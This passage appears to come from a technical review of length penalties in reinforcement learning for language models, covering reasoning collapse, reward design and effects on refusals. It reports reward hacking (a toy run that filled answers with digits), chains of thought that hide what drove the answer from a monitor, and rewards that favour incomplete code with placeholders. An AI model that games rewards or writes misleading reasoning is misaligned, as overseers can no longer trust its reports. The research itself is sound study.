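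As training continued, the share of answers with any explicit reasoning fell from 72 to 0.2 per cent. Hard failures, such as empty queries or products unrelated to the shopper's history, reached 10.5 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent in a run without a length penalty.

Before the model stopped writing any reasoning, it went through a stage where it wrote only one reasoning token. The researchers tested whether this token contained compressed reasoning. Deleting it lowered quality by 11 points, but replacing it with a token from another answer changed quality by only 0.2 points. Quality evidently depended on having some token in that position to mark the start of the final answer, but which token it was made no difference, so the model had already stopped reasoning by this stage.

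### When every answer has the same length

A toy experiment failed in the opposite direction. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was

−|20 − length in characters|

which is 20 minus the length for any answer over 20 characters. The software stopped each answer at 256 tokens. Before the run had covered a hundredth of the data, the model was answering every prompt with random numbers up to the cap.

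A likely reason is that the reward depended on the number of characters, while the cap was set in tokens. An ordinary 100-word summary has about 600 characters and earns about −580. If each digit takes one token, an answer that fills the 256-token cap with digits earns −236. Switching from words to digits therefore greatly raised the reward.

After that, learning stopped. All eight answers to a prompt earned −236, so each equalled the group mean and the standard deviation was zero. The advantage formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the result to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. A single 255-digit answer would have received an advantage of +2.65 and restored the signal, but the policy no longer produced such answers. Only the KL term still had an effect, reducing the policy's divergence from the original model while the reward stayed flat.

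A group of equally long answers gives the model nothing to learn from only if nothing else separates their rewards. If some are right and others wrong, the model can still learn from the difference in correctness. A rising share of groups with identical rewards is still a useful warning of collapse. In the runs of *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that collapsed, this share passed one half about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35 per cent.

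### Collapse without a length penalty

Reasoning can also shrink without a length penalty. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on yes-or-no judgements from Netflix, such as whether a user's query breaches sensitivity guidelines. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched a human label and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses shortened abruptly after about 70 steps.

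In Dong and colleagues' figures, reasoning length roughly halves, from about 300 tokens to 170 on one task and from 280 to 150 on another, although they describe it as collapsing towards zero. Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both labels equal weight, fell moderately, from 0.805 to 0.749 on the first task and from 0.539 to 0.519 on the second. Qwen improved on one of the four tasks, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved on all of them.

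Their explanation is that the policy learned early in training that guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as deliberating. Versions of GRPO that remove its length bias barely helped. A length bonus given only for correct answers below 1,000 tokens raised the first task's score to 0.851, but a length bonus given regardless of correctness produced gibberish up to the 8,192-token limit.

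In other experiments, responses shrank much more drastically without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO drove responses to nearly zero length. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on one harmful example, its answers fell from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps. Length dropped before accuracy did. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025), a 0.5-billion-parameter model failed by sometimes writing about ten tokens and sometimes reaching the maximum length.

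### Does reasoning earn its reward?

Without a penalty, response length seems to follow whatever improves the score. Reasoning may add little on yes-or-no labels, where a guess is often right, and more on competition problems, where a guess is nearly always wrong. Training can also lengthen reasoning after it stops improving the score. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, responses kept growing on simple questions that the model already answered perfectly. The paper attributes this to a training loss that gives longer sequences more credit.

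A length penalty adds a reward for brevity even where reasoning helps. Reducing or restricting the penalty may therefore keep a penalised mathematics run from collapsing, but it can't help the Netflix models, which were trained without one.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The comparison of β values used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and very few runs per setting. The experiments on the two faults and the toy run used models with 1.5 billion. The largest model to collapse in the penalised mathematics runs was Dai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model. *Ring-Zero* uses a far larger model, but it shows growth without length control, so it provides little evidence of how a model of that size would respond to a penalty.

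A stronger model should produce fewer all-wrong groups and more all-correct ones, which would make penalties on wrong answers less dangerous and bonuses for short correct answers more dangerous. RLHF may offer some protection because a reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, so length is rarely the only reason their rewards differ. No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction.

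## What else does a length penalty change?

Developers and safety researchers read a model's chain of thought to find out what led to its answer. A penalty that shortens the reasoning could remove that information, but researchers disagree about whether it does. They have also measured effects on how often a model reconsiders its work and how it refuses requests. All the training in these experiments used verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics, so the results don't directly show what a length penalty does in RLHF.

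### A hint in the question

A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model answers a question from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and chooses B. It then gets the same question with an extra sentence, such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D". If it now chooses D, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would acknowledge that. The faithfulness score is

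switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Arora and Zanette ran this test on 5,000 MMLU questions with their 7-billion-parameter models. The original model scored 0.622. After training with penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the scores were 0.583, 0.480, 0.518 and 0.515. They concluded that more compression generally makes a model less faithful, though every penalised model scored well above the 0.301 of a comparable model without reasoning training. The scores do not fall steadily as the weight rises. There is also no score for a model with the same training and no penalty, so some of the drop may come from the mathematics training itself.

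Feron and a co-author found the opposite. They used the same reward to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and faithfulness rose in both with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. The rise was roughly proportional to how much the model's reasoning had shortened on MATH-500. Faithfulness also rose in the 7-billion-parameter models they tested from Arora and Zanette's study.

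### Mentioning the hint or relying on it

The two studies use different rules for counting a chain of thought as faithful. Arora and Zanette searched it for words such as "Stanford" or "Professor". Feron and a co-author had a language model judge whether the chain of thought used the hint to justify the answer. The table applies both rules to three invented chains of thought, each from a model that switched its answer to D.

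| Chain of thought | Mentions the hint | Relies on the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor says D and probably knows, so D." | Faithful | Faithful |
| "The professor says D, but I should work it out myself", then an argument for D | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| An argument for D with no reference to the professor | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

A penalty could lower the first score and raise the second by making it rarer for reasoning to mention the hint without relying on it. Suppose that out of 100 switched answers, 62 mention the hint and 20 of those rely on it. If training reduces the mentions to 52 and increases the reliant answers to 30, the first score falls by ten points and the second rises by ten. The stricter rule is closer to what a reader wants to know, because reasoning that sets the hint aside and then follows it is misleading about what drove the answer. However, the stricter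 rule depends on the judge's reading of the text, which makes it less repeatable than a crude word search.

The position of the hint also matters, as putting it at the start, middle or end of the prompt gave quite different rates. When Feron and the co-author tried to reproduce the earlier scores with a word search, they succeeded for all but one model, but only after trying the hint in several places. They mostly used the middle, which is more common in the literature and made models switch most often. So the definition is probably the main reason for the disagreement, but it is not the only difference between the two tests.

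Both scores also share a weakness. A model that answers inconsistently will sometimes choose the hinted option by chance, and the test counts this as unfaithful even though the hint had no influence for the reasoning to acknowledge. If a length penalty makes answers less consistent, the score can fall even though the model acknowledges the hints that do affect it no less often than before.

### Is the rise just a result of shorter answers?

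In the original Qwen3-4B, faithfulness varied with the length of the answer. Perhaps the penalty only made the model write more answers of the lengths at which it was already faithful. Feron and the co-author tested this by sorting the switched answers into groups by length. They took the original model's faithfulness rate in each group and weighted it by how often the penalised model wrote answers of that length:

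expected rate = sum over lengths of (share of the penalised model's answers at that length × original model's rate at that length)

For example, suppose the original model is faithful in 40 per cent of short answers and 20 per cent of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each. Its overall rate is 30 per cent. If a penalised model writes 90 per cent short answers, the change in length alone would raise the rate to 38 per cent. If the actual rate were 50 per cent, length would not explain 12 of the 20 points of increase, or 60 per cent of it.

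In the real data, about 59 per cent of the rise was unexplained for the model with the strongest penalty, so a shift towards shorter answers cannot account for all of it. The shift may not account for the other 41 per cent either, because the calculation shows only what would happen if length were all that changed. Answers of equal length may also come from different questions. A question that takes the penalised model 300 tokens may have taken the original model 1,000, and the two models may switch on different questions. Comparing them on questions where both switched would be a cleaner test.

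A follow-up test agrees with the main result. Feron and the co-author showed each model its own chain of thought and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They also asked the question in reverse, to cancel out any tendency to answer yes. Where the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely to report using it. This held even when it was shown the original model's reasoning instead of its own, so the difference does not come only from the text provided. They found no convincing explanation for the increase.

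### Predicting what the model will do

Hints test only one kind of influence. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, also used a broader measure, which asks whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's other answers. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure: a cap on output, a target length stated in the prompt, and the group-relative term from Kimi k1.5. The models then made decisions such as whether a patient has diabetes. Other language models saw one patient's details and the model's answer, and predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the chain of thought and then with it. The score is

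(accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the reasoning raises the observers' accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, for instance, it has removed a third of their errors.

This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. A target length shortened Olmo's reasoning by about 70 per cent and lowered its score from 38.4 to around 21 per cent. But the group-relative term shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 per cent and raised the score from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent, so shorter reasoning was not always less informative.

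Most of the losses came from models that had become less consistent. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60 per cent of the time, no explanation can let an observer predict its answer more often than that. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this limit by sampling ten answers to each question. In most of the settings that got worse, the drop in the limit explained more than half of the loss. Across all 15 settings, the change in the score correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in reasoning length (0.46).

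The diabetes task shows how a length penalty can make a model's reasoning misleading. The original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99 per cent of the others, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target length, it answered yes about half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably matched that reasoning. The score on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent.

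Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the hint experiment. A monitor, a language model that read only the chain of thought, had to detect whether a user's preferences or a biasing sentence in a medical question had changed the answer. The trained models' chains of thought mentioned such influences about as often as the original models' did, and detection got worse only under very heavy compression. This is possibly because a mention may need only a single sentence, so leaving it out would barely reduce the length penalty. The comparison is again with models that had no extra training, so it doesn't show how much of any change the length pressure caused.

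### A length reward that the reasoning does not mention

A model can also learn a length preference that its reasoning doesn't reveal. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asked three models to answer within a word limit but rewarded them only for exceeding it. This reward is the opposite of a length penalty, but it can be checked just as mechanically. By the end of training, all three models exceeded the limit every time, sometimes writing three times as many words as allowed, while their reasoning was mainly about staying within it.

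A monitor that read the reasoning did poorly. On a scale where 1 means that it flags every violation caused by the reward and raises no false alarms, it scored 0.31 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.23 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.08 for an NVIDIA Nemotron model. It also did poorly when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer directly conflicted with the prompt. The scores were then 0.15, 0.37 and 0.05. The score was highest for gpt-oss-120b because its reasoning, though no longer than gpt-oss-20b's, listed the topics it planned to cover, which made a long answer foreseeable.

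The chain of thought also did not reveal the missing methods in Feron and the co-author's refactoring test, which looks like the same problem in the other direction. But Yan and Hewitt did not reward short answers, so it is untested whether a length penalty's influence is equally hard to see in the chain of thought.

### Less backtracking in less text

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "actually" and go back over a step. Arora and Zanette counted these backtracking phrases on MATH500 and found that they fell from an average of 19.14 per answer to 6.39 at the strongest length penalty.

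The answers were also shorter, averaging 1,678 tokens instead of 4,086. If the model had backtracked at the same rate per token as before, it would have done so about 7.9 times in the shorter answers. The last column of the table shows this adjustment for all three habits.

| Habit, times per answer | Original model | Penalty weight 0.4 | Expected from shorter answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 19.1 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
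| Checking | 4.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Trying another approach | 6.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Nearly 90% of the fall in backtracking would be expected from the shorter text alone. Checking fell further below its expected level than backtracking did, which is a little more worrying. However, these are keyword counts, and the table again lacks a model trained without a penalty.

Feron and a co-author found that backtracking per token also declined in their own runs during training on mathematics. Among correct answers to the same problem, they found that the longest tended to contain more backtracking per token than the shortest. Rewarding short answers therefore also rewarded less backtracking, which likely caused the decline. The change did not fully carry over to the hinted MMLU questions, where models trained with and without a penalty backtracked at about the same rate when they followed the hint.

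Losing some of this reasoning may be harmless. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, 2025) reports that another method for shortening reasoning cut output by 50 to 80 per cent while maintaining accuracy, and attributes the saving to reducing repetition, excessive self-checking and needless exploration. But with Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 84.4 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent for the same training without a penalty, so the model had lost some reasoning it needed. It is unclear whether that reasoning was backtracking, checking or something else.

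### Blunter refusals

Feron and the co-author also gave three models about 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception from the safety benchmark SaladBench. A language-model judge sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals that explained themselves, and terse hard refusals. All three models gave more hard refusals when trained with a length-penalty weight of 0.4 than with a weight of zero.

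| Model | Approximate rise in hard refusals | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5 percentage points | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 7 billion parameters | 8 percentage points | 7.1 |
| Nemotron Nano, 8 billion parameters | 3 percentage points | 2.4 |

Soft refusals fell, while overall refusal rates changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. The penalty seems to have affected how the models refused more than whether they refused. The researchers had expected full compliance to rise, since complying without a caveat also saves tokens, but it did not rise consistently.

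A short refusal may be enough for a request that really is fraudulent, but a user with a legitimate purpose loses the explanation that would have helped them rephrase their request. The test did not include such users. The standard deviations reflect only the number of prompts, not differences between training runs. This makes the small Nemotron result the least certain, though all three models changed in the same direction.

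### Ordinary chat

Feron and a co-author looked for changes that nobody had thought to test, using 100 single-turn requests from WildBench, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, each after 100 training steps, one with a penalty weight of 0.4 and the other with a weight of zero. A judge read only the final answers and looked for confident falsehoods, confusion, a hostile or crude tone, and too much or too little information. The two versions had very similar results.

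This suggests that the penalty does not cause large changes in everyday answers, and the comparison isolates the penalty's effect. But the comparison is a weak test for rare faults. If a fault appeared in 5 per cent of one model's answers and 10 per cent of the other's, a sample of 100 could not reliably distinguish the difference from chance. The judge may also have missed omissions, as the judges in Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes often did. The comparison also excluded the more heavily compressed model that dropped methods from Python classes.

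## How can the reward favour short answers without favouring incomplete ones?

A developer can reward brevity without deducting a fixed amount per token from every answer. Recent designs penalize length only in answers that have passed a check, tie the size of the length term to the quality of the answer, or stop penalizing length once answers are short enough. The file from the earlier example shows how each design treats missing work. A complete version has 1,200 tokens and scores 0.80, a tighter complete version has 1,000 tokens and also scores 0.80, and a version with placeholders has 300 tokens and scores 0.72. A plain deduction of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens lowers these scores to 0.68, 0.70 and 0.69, so the version with placeholders beats the ordinary complete one. In the designs below that compare answers within a group, these three versions form the group.

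### Charging for length only after the task is solved

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a coding agent with 4 billion parameters that works on whole software projects. In each run the agent reads files, edits them and executes commands over many turns, and hidden tests then decide whether it has solved the task. The reward is therefore verifiable. A run that finishes, passes the tests and contains n generated tokens earns

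R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α · ln(n/N) if n > N

where N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. A run that solves the task but hits a limit on tokens, turns or time earns 0.5. An unsolved task earns nothing, however short the run. The count n covers reasoning, prose and commands, but not the text that the tools return.

Suppose α is 0.1 and N is 8,000 (both values are illustrative), and the agent makes eight attempts at one task.

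| Run | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in 8,000 tokens | 1.00 | +1.36 |
| Solved in 16,000 tokens | 0.93 | +1.20 |
| Solved in 32,000 tokens | 0.86 | +1.04 |
| Solved, but stopped by a limit | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Unsolved (each of four) | 0 | −0.95 |

Beyond the allowance, each doubling of length lowers the reward by about 0.07, so an extra token lowers it less the longer the run already is. Here training reinforces all four solved runs, the shorter ones slightly more. If all eight attempts had succeeded, their rewards would have differed only because of length, which is one of the conditions that can lead to collapse. Kim and colleagues avoid this by discarding any group whose runs all had the same test result, and they make that check before applying the length penalty.

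The penalty was introduced in the third of five training rounds because the agent's reasoning had been getting longer each round. In that round, the agent's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 53.4 to 58.3 per cent, while its mean output fell from about 16,300 tokens to 13,200. Each round also brought new training tasks, so the penalty may not have caused the improvement. The agent does not seem to have saved tokens by skipping checks, since the share of runs with a verification step rose from 53.4 per cent in the original model to 94.3 per cent in the final one.

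Suppose the tests for the example file call the missing functions. With an allowance of 500 tokens and α at 0.1, the complete file scores 0.91, the tighter one 0.93 and the placeholder version 0. With an allowance of 2,000 tokens, both complete files score 1, so the reward gives no incentive to shorten either. The gate works well here because the length term is much smaller than the full point that separates success from failure.

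### Why a reward model needs a different gate

Reward model scores have no natural boundary between success and failure, so a developer has to choose one. Suppose the penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens applies only to answers that score above 0.75. The complete files still earn 0.68 and 0.70 after the penalty. The placeholder version falls below the threshold and keeps its full 0.72, so it now beats both. The threshold has made the incentive worse than under the plain penalty. An incomplete answer below the threshold beats a complete one above it whenever the penalty on the complete answer is larger than its advantage in score.

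Li and colleagues tested gated penalties of this kind in RLHF. With every threshold they tried, the policy earned less task reward than under ordinary GRPO, and its answers became shorter than those of the original model. They blame the abrupt change at the threshold.

A bonus for short, good answers avoids that problem, since it can never push a good answer below a worse one that receives no bonus. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses such a bonus in RLHF, together with a length term that has no gate. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model, a language model that reasons before it scores, compares each answer with the next one, and the last with the first. It rates both answers in each comparison for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and an answer's base score is the average of its two ratings.

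Responses lengthened quickly in this training, mostly in the reasoning, which the reward model does not see. NVIDIA therefore treats the reasoning and the final answer separately. For each part, an answer of length ℓ gets the weight

w = 1 − (ℓ − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

which is 1 for the shortest in the group and 0 for the longest. Subtracting the group's average weight makes the adjustments sum to zero, and half of the result is added to the base score. The response with the shortest reasoning then receives a further 0.5, but only if its base score is at or above the 80th percentile of the group. The same rule applies to the shortest final answer. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30 per cent during training without a loss of accuracy.

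On a scale from 1 to 5, the example scores of 0.80 and 0.72 become 4.20 and 3.88. Counting only the final answers, the weights are 0 for the complete file, 0.22 for the tighter one and 1 for the placeholders, and the rewards are

4.00, 4.11 and 4.18

The placeholder version gets the higher reward. Its score of 3.88 is below the 80th percentile, so it does not qualify for the bonus. But the term without a gate always puts the shortest answer half a point ahead of the longest, and the missing code lowers the score by only 0.32 points. The gap from that term would still be half a point if the two answers differed by ten tokens.

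A developer can avoid favouring incomplete answers by treating the length of the reasoning and the length of the final answer separately. If a model's outputs are growing mainly because its reasoning is getting longer, the developer can penalise only the reasoning, so that the length of the file the user receives does not reduce the reward. NVIDIA gave both parts the same coefficient.

### Dividing the score instead of subtracting from it

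Subtraction gives a short answer the same advantage whether the answer is good or worthless. Li and colleagues propose dividing the score by a quantity that increases with length. Their method is called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³:

R′ = R / (1 + α · ℓ / mean ℓ)

The mean is the average length of the answers to the same prompt. With α at 0.33, halving an answer of average length adds about 0.11 to the reward if its score is 1, but only 0.01 if its score is 0.1. A low-scoring answer therefore gains little from being short.

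The division only works for scores that are not negative. Dividing −2 by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so a bad answer would get a higher reward by being longer. For RLHF, Li and colleagues subtract a reference answer's score from the raw score and pass the difference through a sigmoid, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

The results for Qwen3-8B are among the best published for length control in RLHF. Arena-Hard-Auto is a chat benchmark judged by a language model, and its scores here are not corrected for length. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

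| | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2% | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5% | 1,670 |
| GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8% | 765 |

Most of the improvement on Arena-Hard-Auto came from RLHF itself, since ordinary GRPO alone raised the score to 90.6. GR³ kept that gain, added two points and returned answers to their original length. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 40.1 to 33.9 per cent, while GR³ raised it to 44.1.

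Li and colleagues also trained models on programming problems with automatic checks. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench with GR³, using 7,504 tokens, and 42.4 per cent with ordinary GRPO, using 10,956 tokens. The token counts include long reasoning, so they are weak evidence about complete files.

Dividing by the mean length is meant to avoid a problem with Arora and Zanette's reward, which divides by the standard deviation. When all the answers to an easy problem have nearly the same length, the standard deviation is small, so a few extra tokens count as a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained with Arora and Zanette's reward at a weight of 0.2, accuracy on the easier MATH500 problems was 60.5 per cent, compared with 87.2 for ordinary GRPO and 88.7 for GR³. On the hard AIME 2024 problems it was 41.3 per cent, about the same as for GRPO.

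Whether GR³ protects the complete file depends on α, for which Li and colleagues used very different values in the two kinds of training.

| α | Complete | Tighter | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (mathematics and code) | 0.542 | 0.573 | 0.644 |
| 0.00133 (RLHF) | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.720 |

The placeholder version earns a higher reward than the ordinary complete file when α exceeds about 0.11, and a higher reward than the tighter complete file when α exceeds about 0.14. Li and colleagues argue that multiplication prevents a model from gaining reward by being brief at the expense of the task. This is true for answers that score close to zero, but the placeholder version keeps nine tenths of the score, and saving 900 tokens can make up for the missing tenth.

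They choose α with a calibration test at the start of training. An imaginary answer with the group's best score and average length must earn at least the group's mean reward, and they take the largest α for which this holds in nearly all groups. The example passes the test at α = 0.33, because an answer of 833 tokens scoring 0.80 would earn 0.60, and the group's mean is 0.59. But no answer in the group has both that score and that length. The placeholder version lowers the average length, so both complete files are longer than average. Their advantages are −1.04 and −0.31, while the placeholder version's is +1.35. A calibration test on a typical good answer therefore gives little protection when the good answers are long because they are complete.

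The tiny α used in RLHF is much safer in the example, though it may not stay safe throughout a run. The sigmoid is nearly flat for high scores. If two answers beat the reference by 8 and 7 raw points, the sigmoid turns their scores into 0.9997 and 0.9991. With an α of 0.00133, the better answer loses its lead if it is longer than the other by half the group's average length, even though a gap of one raw point reflects a clear preference. This may partly explain why length in these RLHF runs first rose and later fell. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the removal of redundant text after quality had stabilised.

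### Computing the advantage from quality alone

As the example from *DRPO* showed, a length term inside the reward can turn a good answer's advantage negative. This can happen even when the term leaves that answer's own reward unchanged, because it shifts the group's mean. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often this happens. When they applied GR³ with α at 0.3 to stored groups of answers, 11.7 per cent of the advantages changed sign, averaged over three sources of scores. Only 0.3 per cent did when they converted the same scores to pass or fail, so the problem is much more common with a reward model's finely graded scores.

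Their remedy is to calculate each advantage A from the quality scores and to add the length term afterwards:

A′ = A + λ · h

The term h is zero unless A is positive and the answer is shorter than the average length of the answers with positive advantages, so longer good answers are not penalised. Below that average, h rises as the answer gets shorter and reaches 1 when the answer is half the average length or less. Since λ is never negative, the length term cannot change whether an answer is encouraged or discouraged.

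The strength λ changes from group to group. In the main experiments, which did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, it was

λ = s · (0.3 + 0.3 · (1 − d/s))

where s is the distance from the 25th percentile of the scores to the highest score, and d is the range of scores among the answers with positive advantages. If those answers score almost the same, brevity counts for more. If their scores differ clearly, it counts for less.

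In the example the mean score is 0.773. The complete files have advantages of +0.027 each and the placeholder version −0.053. The tighter file receives a bonus of 0.004, so the final values are

+0.027, +0.031 and −0.053

which is the order a developer would want. The protection disappears if the group also contains a broken program that scores 0.20. The mean score drops to 0.63, and all three other answers are now above it. Their average length is 833 tokens, so the placeholder version earns the full bonus, about 0.10, and the complete files earn none. The advantages become +0.17 for each complete file and +0.19 for the placeholders. "Quality" decides only which side of the group's average an answer is on, and a poor group makes an incomplete answer look good.

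Weng and colleagues accept such changes of order among the favoured answers and measured how often they occur. With a learned reward model, the length term reversed 3.5 per cent of pairs overall, 12.3 per cent of pairs in the fifth with the closest advantages, and none in the fifth with the widest gaps. It therefore preserves the order when answers clearly differ in quality. But an omission that lowers the score only slightly produces a close pair, where reversals do occur.

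They compared the rule with GR³ and the NVIDIA method by training models on open-ended prompts, with settings chosen to make responses about a third shorter than those from training without a length penalty. They measured what share of the quality gain from unpenalised training each method kept.

| Model | New rule | GR³ | NVIDIA's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 102.0% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 98.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |

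The Qwen3-4B figures are averages over three training runs per method, and the new rule performed best in each. Some trade-off remains, since a stronger setting that shortened responses by 46 per cent kept 74.1 per cent of the gain. The comparison also does not quite test GR³ as its developers ran it, because Weng and colleagues used a different reference for the sigmoid and an α more than 200 times larger than Li and colleagues used in RLHF.

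One of the three benchmarks, IFBench, checks whether answers obey precise instructions, which is closer to completeness than a judgement of overall quality. Qwen3-4B scored 29.2 before training and 26.9 after training for quality alone. It scored 26.0 with the new rule, 25.1 with GR³ and 24.8 with the NVIDIA method. Most of the decline under the new rule therefore came from the reward model rather than from length. When a language model instead scored the answers against a list of criteria for each prompt, training for quality alone raised the IFBench score to 33.1, and adding the new rule gave 33.4 with 28 per cent fewer tokens. Changing what the reward measured affected IFBench scores more than changing the length rule.

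### Relaxing the pressure when answers are short enough

A different approach is to set a budget for average length and apply pressure only while the model exceeds it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, do this for mathematics with verifiable rewards. With a budget of B tokens, an answer of length L earns

R′ = R − λ · max((L − B)/B, 0)

and after each batch the training program updates the penalty weight:

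λ ← λ + η · (mean length / B − 1)

Here η is a step size. The weight rises while the average answer is over budget and falls when it is under, but never below zero. Once the model stays within the budget, the weight falls to zero and the length term stops affecting training.

The cost has a floor at zero for a reason. The textbook version of the method charges λ · (L − B)/B without the floor, which pays the model for every token it stays below the budget. Liu and colleagues found that this drove answers to become extremely short. In the example, with a budget of 1,000 tokens and λ at 0.5, the rewards are:

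| | Complete | Tighter | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the floor | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Without the floor | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

With the floor, the more concise complete file gets a higher reward than the version with placeholders. The ordinary complete file still gets a lower reward than the placeholder version at any λ above 0.4, and the problem is worse for longer programs. If a complete program needs 6,000 tokens and a version with placeholders fits the budget but scores 0.08 lower, the placeholder version gets the higher reward once λ exceeds 0.016. The budget limits the average length over many prompts, so the program could stay long while chat answers became shorter, but the penalty applies to every answer over the budget until the average comes down.

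Liu and colleagues also cap λ at B/(maximum length − B). With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1, and a correct answer at the maximum length earns zero, the same as a wrong answer within the budget. No correct answer can earn less than zero. This guarantee depends on correct answers scoring a full point more than wrong ones before the penalty. If a within-budget answer scored 0.72 and a maximum-length answer scored 0.80, the cap would have to be 0.08 to stop the shorter one from earning more.

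With this budget, DeepScaleR used 52 per cent fewer tokens on four mathematics tests, and its average accuracy fell from 51.1 to 50.3 per cent. The loss was larger on the hard AIME 2024 problems, where accuracy fell from 38.8 to 34.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward an idealised version of the method can lose compared with the best policy that meets the budget. They describe this limit as often loose, and at these settings it is 50 percentage points, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

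Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, instead switched the penalty on and off during training. Their model, Arbiter, reads a competitive-programming problem and an attempted solution, and decides whether the program is correct. If it rejects the program, it must also supply an input on which the program fails. Arbiter can write and run its own tests over several turns before it answers. A judging system runs the program on the input, which makes the reward verifiable. Most of the reward for rejecting a program depends on whether the program fails on that input.

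In the phases when the penalty is active, a run loses 0.6 if it meets three conditions:

- its reward is at least 0.9
- at least a quarter of the runs in its group share the group's highest reward
- it is longer than the upper quartile of the runs that share that reward

Failed attempts and rare successes on hard problems incur no length penalty. A failed rejection earns a reward of at most 0.20, so even a penalised success earns more.

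Deng and colleagues alternated phases with and without the length penalty, which gave the model room for longer investigations while limiting growth in length. In a training run with the penalty active at every step, median length first fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200. As it fell further, to 12,900, the median number of turns dropped from 10 to 7. The share of faulty programs that Arbiter could break fell from 62.3 to 59.1 per cent. That loss is small and comes from one comparison, but fewer turns probably meant less testing, which a user would not see in the final verdict. In a training run without any length control, responses grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 steps, and the share of attempts abandoned, nearly all for running out of time, almost doubled to 26.6 per cent.

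The rule would have no effect on the example file, because no version reaches 0.9. If a developer lowered the threshold to 0.75, the complete file would fall to 0.20, below the placeholders at 0.72, while the tighter file would stay at 0.80. The rule would also seldom apply with a reward model, because answers rarely tie for the highest score.

### What if the score misses the omission?

All these calculations assume that the missing code lowers the score. The table below shows the rewards when it doesn't, either because the reward model also gives the placeholder version 0.80 or because no test calls the missing functions. The units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

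| Design | Complete | Tighter | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, allowance of 500 tokens, α = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| NVIDIA | 4.00 | 4.11 | 5.00 |
| Li and colleagues, α = 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Weng and colleagues, with a broken program in the group | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.24 |
| Liu and colleagues, budget of 1,000 tokens, λ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Deng and colleagues, threshold lowered to 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

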